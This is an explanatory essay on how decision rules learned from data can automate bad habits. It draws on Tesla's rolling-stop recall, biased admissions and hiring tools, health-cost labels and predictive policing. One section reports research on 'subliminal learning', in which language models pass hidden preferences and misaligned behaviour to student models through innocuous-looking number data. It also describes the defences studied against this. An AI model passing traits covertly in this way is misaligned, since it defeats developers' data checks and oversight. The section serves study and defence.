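# Reviewing learned decision rules, and whether to automate bad habits found in data

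## Written rules, learned rules and the rolling stop

A decision rule is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an answer or an action. A bank uses one to approve or refuse a loan, and a self-driving car applies many every second. There are two main ways to make such rules for a computer. In the older way, a person, or these days another program, writes the procedure as explicit code or text. This is a written rule. In the other, engineers collect records of past cases and fit a mathematical function to them until its outputs resemble what happened in the records. The resulting procedure, which nobody wrote, is called a learned rule.

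The difference between written and learned rules matters most when the records contain bad habits. To make a computer repeat a bad habit, a programmer has to write it into the code, where colleagues and sometimes a regulator can find it. A learned rule can pick up the habit from the records without anyone deciding that it should. One response is to replace learned rules with code that people can read, or to check them against such code. People would still have to decide whether to automate the habit in either form, and which decisions to keep for themselves.

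In what American drivers call a rolling stop, a driver slows down at a stop sign and looks around but never fully stops. It is a convenient first case because Tesla's software has done it under both written and learned rules. Between 2020 and 2022, some Tesla cars made rolling stops because the company's engineers had written a function for them. In 2023, a newer version of the software, trained on recordings of human driving, rolled through a stop sign during a live video stream. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that this version contained no line of code about stop signs.

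### The rule Tesla wrote

Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called "Full Self-Driving", or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a small group of owners testing the beta version. The update introduced a function that Tesla called "rolling stop", which operated at all-way stops, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign.

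The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, publishes the notices that carmakers file when they recall vehicles. In the notice for this function, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed seven conditions that had to hold together:

1. the driver had switched the function on in the FSD Beta settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way-stop intersection;
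3. it was moving at less than 5.6 mph (about 9 km/h);
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
7. every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

When all seven conditions were met, the car went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph without stopping. If any one of them failed, the car came to a complete stop. A reader who has never programmed can work out from this that the car would roll through on a clear, empty morning where two 25 mph streets meet, but would stop if one of those streets had a limit of 35 mph.

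Tesla's notice does not explain what makes a moving car "relevant" or how much visibility is "sufficient", and the conditions about traffic and pedestrians depend on whether the cameras detect a cyclist. Readers can therefore learn from the seven conditions what Tesla intended, but not how often the car would get it wrong. The notice also describes the conditions only in English and does not include the code.

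A rule is reviewable if a competent person can read, understand and correct it in the time available. Apart from its undefined words, the rolling-stop function did well on all three counts, and the correction was quick once it began. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its operating limits, and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 Model S, X, 3 and Y vehicles. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, as would be expected, since the defect was an intended feature. Tesla disabled the function in a software release that it planned to send over the air from early February, so no owner had to visit a workshop. Tesla added in its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that later beta releases would not contain the function either.

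Because the rule was written down and already had a fallback, anyone who had read it knew that the cars would come to a complete stop at an all-way stop once the function was off.

Noticing the problem took much longer than fixing it. The function had been on public roads for fifteen months by the time of the recall decision, though for most of that period only a few thousand cars had the beta software. According to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, attention on social media prompted NHTSA to question Tesla about the function. Tesla's engineers could have read the rule at any time, but they had no reason to remove it because the company had added it on purpose.

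### The rule Tesla trained

In August 2023 Musk streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S running version 12 of FSD, which Tesla had not yet released. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the company's driver-assistance software team, sat beside him. Kothari (2023) reported what they said in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++, a programming language, including code that dealt explicitly with roundabouts, and "there's basically none of that in version 12". The new version had no line of code for slowing at speed bumps, giving cyclists room or stopping at stop signs. Tesla had instead trained a neural network to drive as people do, using video from its customers' cars. Musk's claim applies only to the driving instructions, because a network still needs ordinary software around it to run.

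Some terms are needed here. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and a neural network is a model with a very large number of them. In a car the inputs are camera images (version 12 used eight cameras at 36 frames a second) and the outputs are driving actions such as steering and speed. Training is the process of setting the parameters so that the outputs come close to recorded answers. Each recorded answer is a label. If x stands for the input at some recorded moment, y for the label and θ for all the parameters together, training by imitation in its standard form looks for

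θ that minimises Σ ℓ( f(x; θ), y )

where f(x; θ) is the model's output, ℓ measures how far that output lies from the label, and the sum runs over all the recorded moments. When the aim is to copy drivers, the label is whatever the driver did: the speed, say, at which the car crossed the painted line. Nothing in that number shows whether the driver ought to have crossed at that speed.

At one intersection during the stream, the car slowed for a stop sign but did not halt, and drove on over the painted marker. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs, citing data that Tesla had analysed. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a remark made in a moving car, and Kothari's account includes no sample size or definition of a stop. The definition matters because the dispute is about whether the wheels were completely still. If the figure is roughly right,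 about 995 of every 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign would be rolling stops, and a network that copied drivers faithfully would roll through nearly every sign.

Tesla had already tried to prevent that. Musk said, in Kothari's paraphrase, that the company had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. The car still rolled through this one. A single incident cannot show whether the extra training had failed in general or only at that junction. This was also an early version with other faults, and the car almost ran a red light before Musk took over.

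In 2022 Tesla's engineers could find the rolling stop because someone had written it in one place and given it a name. In a trained network, no single parameter controls what the car does at a stop sign. The network computes the car's speed at the line from a great many parameters, which also affect how the car takes a roundabout or passes a cyclist. An engineer who altered some of them by hand would probably change other behaviour too, and could not tell which behaviour by looking at the parameters.

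Engineers can change the data and train again. They can throw out recordings of rolling stops, collect more recordings of full ones, give each full stop more weight in training, or rewrite the labels so that a driver who rolled appears to have stopped. Tesla's figure implies 995 rolling stops for every 5 full ones, so each full stop would have to count 199 times as heavily as each rolling one for the two groups to have equal weight in training. Throwing out the rolling stops instead would remove 99.5 percent of the recordings made at stop signs.

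Retraining of this kind changes the example that the model copies and produces a new set of parameters. Engineers then have to measure whether the car stops, at many signs and in different weather and traffic. They also have to look for changes elsewhere. A network that has seen many more full stops might, for instance, begin to halt at signs that apply to a side road. After the 2022 recall, by contrast, anyone could deduce the new behaviour from the text of the old rule. Engineers could also put a written check around the network to force a halt at every stop sign. This would leave the learned rule unchanged and bring back a little of the code that version 12 removed.

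### Reading a rule and judging it

Musk denied that the written version was dangerous. "There were no safety issues", he wrote on Twitter at the time of the recall, explaining that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. Tesla said that, as of 27 January 2022, it knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the function. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", according to Insurance Journal. On this view, software that works exactly as its makers intended can still be defective, and the agency titled its letter acknowledging the recall *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022).

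The evidence on both sides was thin. Musk cited 2 mph, a slow walk, but the conditions allowed 5.6 mph, a jog. A clean record from a few thousand cars over a year, and from some tens of thousands over a few months, cannot rule out a modest increase in collisions, and Tesla conceded in the recall notice that entering an intersection without a complete stop may increase the risk. But neither the notice nor NHTSA's letter contains an estimate of that increase. The legal objection was stronger, because the function appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop.

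Musk and the regulator were arguing about the same seven conditions, and both understood them. It therefore helps to separate whether people can read a rule, whether the rule is right, and who may change it. Readable code made it clear what the car would do, but did not resolve whether the car should do it. Rolling through a junction at 3 mph is equally dangerous whether the speed comes from a line of C++ or from a neural network.

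Several parties had some say over the written rule. Drivers had to opt in through a mode called "Assertive". Tesla wrote the function and later removed it through a formally voluntary recall. NHTSA could press for the removal, and the states decide what a stop sign requires. Version 12 added another group, the drivers whose recordings Tesla used. They supplied the behaviour, but hardly any of them can have thought they were setting a rule for other people's cars. Tesla still decides which recordings go into training. A regulator can insist on a result, as Musk said regulators had done, but it can't point to a written clause in the learned version.

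An undesirable pattern is a regularity in the data that those responsible would reject if somebody stated it as a rule. Usually nobody has stated the rule, so we have to imagine their reaction. The rolling stop was stated as a rule, and whether it was rejected depended on who counted as responsible, since Tesla approved it and the regulator objected. The maker's approval cannot be enough for a product that shares the road with other people. Stating the rule is still a useful exercise when the rule is learned from data. Someone at Tesla could write down "cross the line without stopping if nobody seems to be near" as a description of what the recordings contain, and then ask who would approve it.

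### NHTSA's inquiries since 2025

NHTSA has since begun a much larger review of traffic violations by FSD. On 7 October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which it examines whether there may be a safety defect. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most of the reports concern two kinds of event. In the first, cars with FSD engaged drove into intersections against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about behaviour at red lights, plus six crash reports that Tesla had filed under a standing federal order. Four of those six crashes injured someone. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted on the problem there. In the second kind, cars entered opposing lanes, crossed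 double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road the wrong way. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports under the same order about these events. A smaller number of cars went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Some complaints fall under more than one heading, so these counts cannot be added to get a total.

By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and four media reports. Tesla asked for more time on most of the questions. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla explained that a keyword search had returned many records, most of them irrelevant, and that a person still had to read 8,313 of them, at a rate of about 300 a day. Counting incidents would also take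 work if the rule were written down, but an investigator could read the rule before the count was finished.

The first extension ran to 23 February 2026. Electrek (2026) reported a second, to 9 March, for crash video and vehicle data. On 4 March NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to hand over its tests and software changes. In a 20 March memo, it set a 17 April deadline for material on individual crashes.

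None of these documents establishes that the violations are a larger form of version 12's habit, with cars running red lights because people do. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the causal factors and failure mechanisms, so the agency was still looking for them. The inquiry covers every version of FSD, including older ones that relied on written driving code. The violations that NHTSA listed by type involve red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings; stop signs are covered only by the general wording about signs. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely before driving on, which does not look much like a rolling stop. A system that misread the signal or had a faulty map could do the same.

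One of NHTSA's questions could help separate these explanations. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and showing how the software classified the signal, whether that classification was accurate, and what the software planned to do next. Software that classified a red light as green has a perception problem. If it correctly classified the light as red and planned to go anyway, imitation is a serious possibility, though the cause could still be another kind of planning fault. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla's general position is that the person behind the wheel must be ready to intervene at all times.

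A newer case concerns speeding, another habit familiar from human drivers. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The review covers about 1,000 vehicles and so far rests on the petitioner's allegation and three links to video footage. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

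The inquiry that has gone furthest into the learned parts of the software concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and later raised it to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. Outsiders can follow little of the investigation because, Land Line found, nearly all of the 55 documents on its public page were either completely blacked out or Tesla's requests for redaction.

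The agency's questions are public, however. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe the software logic for detecting poor visibility, a kind of question it could have asked in 2022. But it also asked how many examples Tesla had used to train, validate and test two updates to that part of the software, how many of those examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and the dates on which Tesla had enlarged or changed the collection. It requested the cut-off values, the counts of correct and false detections, and ten randomly chosen training examples for each condition that sets off the failsafe. For later updates meant to reduce false alarms, it asked whether Tesla had adjusted a threshold, added data or improved the labels.

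## How habits in past data become decision rules

NHTSA asked Tesla how many training examples it had used. A larger number would not necessarily mean a better rule, because a network trained on a million rolling stops would copy the habit more accurately than one trained on a thousand. This follows from what a fitted model estimates, which is easier to see with a university admissions panel than with a car.

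### What a fitted model estimates

Suppose that a panel has accepted or refused several thousand applicants and that a programmer fits a model to the results. The label is 1 for each applicant the panel accepted and 0 for each one it refused. The model also receives some facts about each applicant, such as exam grades, which statisticians call features. Take all the past applicants with the same features x, and let p be the share of them that the panel accepted. If the model gives each of them the score q, the average squared distance between score and label is

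p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q equals p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training that minimises this error therefore ends up with

f(x) = P(the panel accepted | features x)

or, in words, the probability that the panel accepted an applicant who had those features. Merit does not appear in the formula. The score follows merit only as far as the panel did, and the records cannot show how far that was.

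In an invented example, groups A and B each have 300 qualified applicants. The panel accepted 90 percent of those from A and 60 percent of those from B, or 270 and 180 people, a 60:40 split. The applicants are otherwise alike, so the model gives everyone in A a score of 0.9 and everyone in B a score of 0.6. The next year, each group again has 300 applicants, and the university has 300 places. If it admits those with the highest scores, it takes all 300 applicants from A and nobody from B.

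The panel treated group B unfairly but still accepted most of its applicants. The model estimated the panel's behaviour correctly, but the university then ranked applicants by those estimates, which turned a gap of 0.3 between the groups into the total exclusion of B. If it had drawn lots weighted by the scores, it would have taken about 180 people from A and 120 from B, matching the panel's 60:40 ratio. Few universities would choose students that way, since most want the best applicants first.

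An obvious remedy is to delete the column that records the group. Suppose the university does so but keeps a column for membership of a certain club, which has nothing to do with merit. In group A 80 percent are members, and in group B 20 percent. The 300 members are therefore 240 people from A and 60 from B, and the 300 non-members are the reverse. The model's scores become:

- members: (240 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.6) / 300 = 0.84
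- others: (60 × 0.9 + 240 × 0.6) / 300 = 0.66

All the places go to club members, 240 from A and 60 from B. This 80:20 split is better for group B than 100:0, but still more lopsided than the panel's own decisions. The panel may never have looked at club membership, which raises the score only because members are more likely to come from A.

| Features the model receives | Predicted acceptance | Places for A and B | Average squared error against the panel's decisions |
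|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B | 300 and 0 | 0.165 |
| Club only | 0.84 for members, 0.66 for others | 240 and 60 | 0.179 |
| Neither | 0.75 for everyone | about 150 each, by lot | 0.188 |

The errors in the last column rise as the split becomes fairer. A developer who picked the most accurate of these models would pick the one that excludes group B, because the test measures agreement with the panel.

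### When the label records a biased judgement

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had a program that worked much like this. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, told its history after an official inquiry. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and the school also hoped it would make selection more consistent. Franglen modelled the program on how staff made their choices and adjusted it until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

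The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and published its report on 25 February 1988, according to *St. George's medical school* in Hansard, the parliamentary record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so that is roughly one person for every eight interviewed.

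Franglen's program was a written rule that he fitted to past decisions by hand. A modern developer would let a computer do the fitting, but fitting by hand carried over the bias too. The staff could in principle have read the rule, but *A blot on the profession* records that many of them had no idea what it contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. The 90 to 95 percent correlation would not have alerted them to it, because it measured how well the program copied the panel, and a version that treated women equally would have scored worse.

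The program also introduced no new bias. St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools did. Twelve percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5 percent at the Westminster. Lowry and Macpherson found this worrying because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. Any bias at those schools would be harder to prove if it existed only in the minds of a selection panel.

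Removing names, birthplaces and sex from the program would have ended the direct penalty. But the remaining weights would still have come from the same panel's choices, and they might have kept part of the pattern. In a fuller remedy, trained selectors would grade a set of applications again, without the habit, and the school would fit a new program to their grades. This would take staff time, and the school could no longer use its old decisions as labels.

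The commission wanted all selection staff trained to recognise discrimination and no one person in sole charge of any stage. It also recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national form, because nobody could compare acceptance rates between groups without it. The school made offers to three applicants it had previously turned down. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that after he reported the program, most of his colleagues ostracised him and he heard he had lost any chance of becoming a professor.

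### When the label measures the wrong thing

An accurate label can still produce an undesirable pattern. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and find those who need the most help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example. The software predicted each patient's health care costs, and the health system treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

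Sicker people tend to cost more to treat. But because access to care is unequal, less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Suppose cost rises in proportion to illness, and one group receives 80 percent of the care another receives for the same condition. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give a patient from each group the same score only if the patient from the group receiving less care was 25 percent sicker.

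The study compared the risk scores and health histories of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients the software rated very high-risk, the Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than the White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The health system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its programme, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

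A developer could have run the usual accuracy checks, even separately by race, and missed the error, which was choosing to predict cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and White patients.

The remedy is a better label, and finding one doesn't necessarily require much data. The same work compared three candidates (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) on a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. That was enough for its method to identify the less biased label. Brookings, a Washington research institute, proposes that regulators ask whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They can answer this from the scores alone, without seeing inside the model.

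However, someone first has to define the ideal target and then collect data on it. A count of chronic conditions is closer to medical need than a bill, but a condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, so poor access to care can distort this label as well. The choice of features also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it for the same case. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because both reflect the same gap in access. Adding past spending as a feature can therefore predict cost better but select patients worse.

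If capacity is fixed, changing the label also takes places away from some people, and the share going to patients who are not Black would fall from 82.3 to 53.5 percent. The case for the change is strong if the aim is to help the sickest, because those who lose places are less sick than those who gain them. The exact figures may not apply to other hospitals, because Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they stated this limit themselves.

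### When other features give the group away

Amazon had trouble with features that behaved like the club in the admissions example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. His sources were five people familiar with the work. The programs looked for patterns in ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women.

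A CV can reveal an applicant's sex without stating it. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman says the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's". Neither clue has any bearing on whether someone can write software. Both were presumably rare in the CVs of Amazon's existing engineers, and the tool favoured CVs similar to those it had learned from.

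Engineers can easily delete a word or a list of colleges, but a résumé contains many weaker clues, such as hobbies, volunteer work and phrasing, that a model can combine. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites recent studies in which subtle cultural markers still revealed an applicant's ethnicity after anonymisation. Its own tests use 620 résumés and nine language models, keeping the languages listed on each résumé constant to see whether other clues are enough.

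Deleting every suspicious feature also removes useful information. In the admissions example, the university loses nothing by dropping club membership, because it is unrelated to merit. But the name of a college may indicate an applicant's training as well as her sex, so an employer who removes it loses information about both.

Another remedy is to keep the group column while fitting the model and neutralise it afterwards. In the admissions example, a model fitted on both group and club would give the club no weight. The university could then enter the same average group value for every new applicant, and everyone would get 0.75. Removing the column before training shifted its effect onto the club. The drawback, which the commission also met at St George's, is that the institution has to ask people which group they belong to and keep the answers. The method also doesn't correct labels that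 are biased because the panel penalised something that varies within a group, such as a career break.

Amazon shut the project down, though bias may not have been the only reason. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, says the technology was returning results almost at random. The case is good evidence that proxies can enter a hiring model, but weaker evidence about how hard they are to remove from a model that otherwise works.

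### When decisions produce the next batch of data

Once an institution uses a model to make decisions, those decisions affect which records it collects next. If the university admits nobody from group B, it collects no exam results from B students, so next year's data contain nothing that could correct the mistake.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the consequences of using software that decides where to send patrols from crime records. The model has two neighbourhoods, A and B, one police officer, and an urn with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and its colour decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The proportion of red balls represents the software's estimate of A's share of crime. The aim is for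 each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half. That value depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the old records have a lasting effect. If instead a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent, the officer eventually goes to B every day. Each visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, so B gets more visits, which add more balls.

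Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. They started it with the recorded incidents in the two neighbourhoods that had the most, 609 and 379, and simulated new drug crime at rates estimated from public health data. By those rates, the first neighbourhood should have received 56.7 percent of the police, but its share in the simulation moved towards 100 percent.

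Police also learn of crimes from residents' calls, which do not depend on where the officer went. These reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. If reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60 percent of the patrols. That is close to the correct figure, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

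The correction they propose leaves the software alone and filters its data. If patrols go to A 90 percent of the time, the police should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. In general, let x be the share of patrols that go to A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the two crime rates. The chance that a discovered crime enters the data on a given day is then

- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
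- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both lines, so the two neighbourhoods enter the data in proportion to their crime rates. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The unfiltered predictions swung widely and did not settle near the correct rates, while the filtered predictions fluctuated around those rates, though still with a lot of noise.

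If patrols are split 90:10 between two neighbourhoods with equal crime rates, the filter discards 82 percent of the crimes police discover. Giving each record a weight that shrinks as patrols increase would keep them all, but the few records from the rarely patrolled neighbourhood would then have a large influence on the results. Both methods depend on discoveries and reports matching the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and they warn that their correction may not work where reporting varies in this way.

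Outside policing, an institution can break the loop by collecting the missing cases. A lender, for example, has to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses, to learn whether they would repay.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

For each pattern so far, a person could recognise something in the records, such as a surname, a bill or a college. Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, can apparently pick up a trait from data in which nobody can see it. Developers often train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that students could acquire a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

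*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a student model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. Students sometimes name cats far more often than they did before training. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers intended, could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

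The formula from the admissions example helps explain how this is possible. The teacher's replies are a sample from P(reply | question, instruction), and the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers are likely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the instruction that generated such data fits them better on average than any other. The numbers therefore identify the instruction, although a person reading them would not notice. It is less clear why a student that fits the numbers should also start to prefer cats. Nief and colleagues suggest that the numbers and the preference are entangled in the student's parameters, so a change that reproduces the numbers can also produce the preference.

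The researchers also found that the effect was fragile. Their experiments used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. When the standard opening instruction was the same as in training, one student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9 percent.

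A student model's good behavior after training does not prove that its data are clean. Hu and colleagues' method searches for an instruction that would explain a set of training data. In 18 of 20 attempts, the text it produced named the right animal, while seven of the eight rival methods they tried never did. The method also recovered the trait from data that had not affected the student. When the researchers then changed the training procedure, the effect appeared in models that had shown no sign of it.

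Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary checks of the data would miss the signal. Developers can intervene during training instead. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) penalized the student model whenever it moved too far in a direction associated with the unwanted trait. This cut malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But they had to compare the biased instruction with neutral ones to find that direction, so a developer needs to know which trait to guard against.

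Choosing a teacher and student from different model families offers some protection, since Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models. But Hu and colleagues cite later work in which traits did pass between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. These experiments concern favourite animals and malicious answers, and none shows a preference about job applicants passing from teacher to student through lists of numbers. Still, they mean that a company can be less assured by reading its training data.

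### What language models do with résumés

Employers can also ask a general-purpose language model to screen applicants without training it on their own past decisions. The habits then come from the model's earlier training. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen such models on pairs of applicants who differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The models received 24,024 pairs, based on about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts in the United States, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. No recruiters took part, so the study did not test how people respond to biased advice.

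The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White applicant, and in 443 only the Black one. Gao and colleagues followed the method of a large field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, which had found a similar gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

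None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, one by 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure.

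Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from the further training developers give models to make them behave acceptably. They think the early model repeated a pattern from its training text, later training pushed some models too far the other way, and newer methods have brought at least one back to neutral. Their data are consistent with this, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not vary the training of any model. If they are right, developers can remove the pattern without finding every biased sentence in the training text, but they risk creating the opposite bias, which is no more acceptable in a hiring tool. An employer has to repeat the test whenever it changes models, because even two models from the same company can differ. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B had none.

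Checking that a model treats two names equally is a limited test. Gao and colleagues kept the rest of each profile identical, so their results do not cover other clues, such as colleges and clubs. Comparing only named applicants can also hide an effect that all of them share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés with no name as a control and found that one model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Another model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with a male or female name than with none.

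## Models kept short enough to read

A language model that screens résumés contains no rule about names that a person could look up. Developers who work with tables of past cases can avoid this problem by restricting the computer, before fitting begins, to short rules such as a list of conditions or a points score. The result, called a readable model, is still a learned rule because the data determine the content of each line, but people can read it much as they could read Tesla's seven conditions for a rolling stop.

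### Putting a price on length

A computer that looks only for the fewest errors has little reason to keep a rule short, because an extra condition can often correct a few more of the past cases. Developers of readable models therefore add a charge for length. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, use this objective:

R = share of past cases the rule gets wrong + λ × number of rules

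The computer looks for the list of rules with the lowest R. The developer chooses a small number, λ (lambda), in advance. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1 percent of the cases to be worth adding.

This invented example has 1,000 past cases. The second column shows how many errors the most accurate list of each length makes.

| Rules | Errors | R if λ = 0.05 | R if λ = 0.01 | R if λ = 0.005 |
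|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 220 | **0.270** | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.290 | **0.210** | 0.200 |
| 3 | 182 | 0.332 | 0.212 | **0.197** |
| 4 | 179 | 0.379 | 0.219 | 0.199 |

When λ is 0.01, the computer adds a third rule only if it corrects more than 10 additional cases. It would correct only 8, so the computer stops at two rules. When λ is 0.005, the threshold falls to 5 cases, and the computer adds the third rule. Whoever sets λ decides how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for a shorter model, and those mistakes affect particular people. Some of the 8 corrections may reflect chance patterns in these records that would not recur, so developers compare rules on cases they held back from the fitting.

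### Lists, trees, points and curves

A rule list is a series of "if" lines, and the computer applies the first one that fits the case. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next one. Any rule list can be rewritten as a tree, and vice versa, though one form may be much longer. A sparse tree has few branches.

Older programs build a tree by choosing the best question at each step and never going back, which can produce a large tree where a small one would do as well. Newer programs search more widely but take longer. In *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), the SPLIT method took about 10 seconds on one dataset, while GOSDT, a program that looks for the provably best tree, took about 1,000. Their trees scored about equally well on error and size combined.

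A points score gives or takes away a few points for each fact and converts the total into a risk. One example for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years has five lines. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, adds another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or over. For a total of s points, the risk is

1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

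or 27 percent at 0 points, 50 percent at 1 and 73 percent at 2. Doctors have long written such scores by hand. Here a program chose both the facts and the points.

Additive models replace the points with curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

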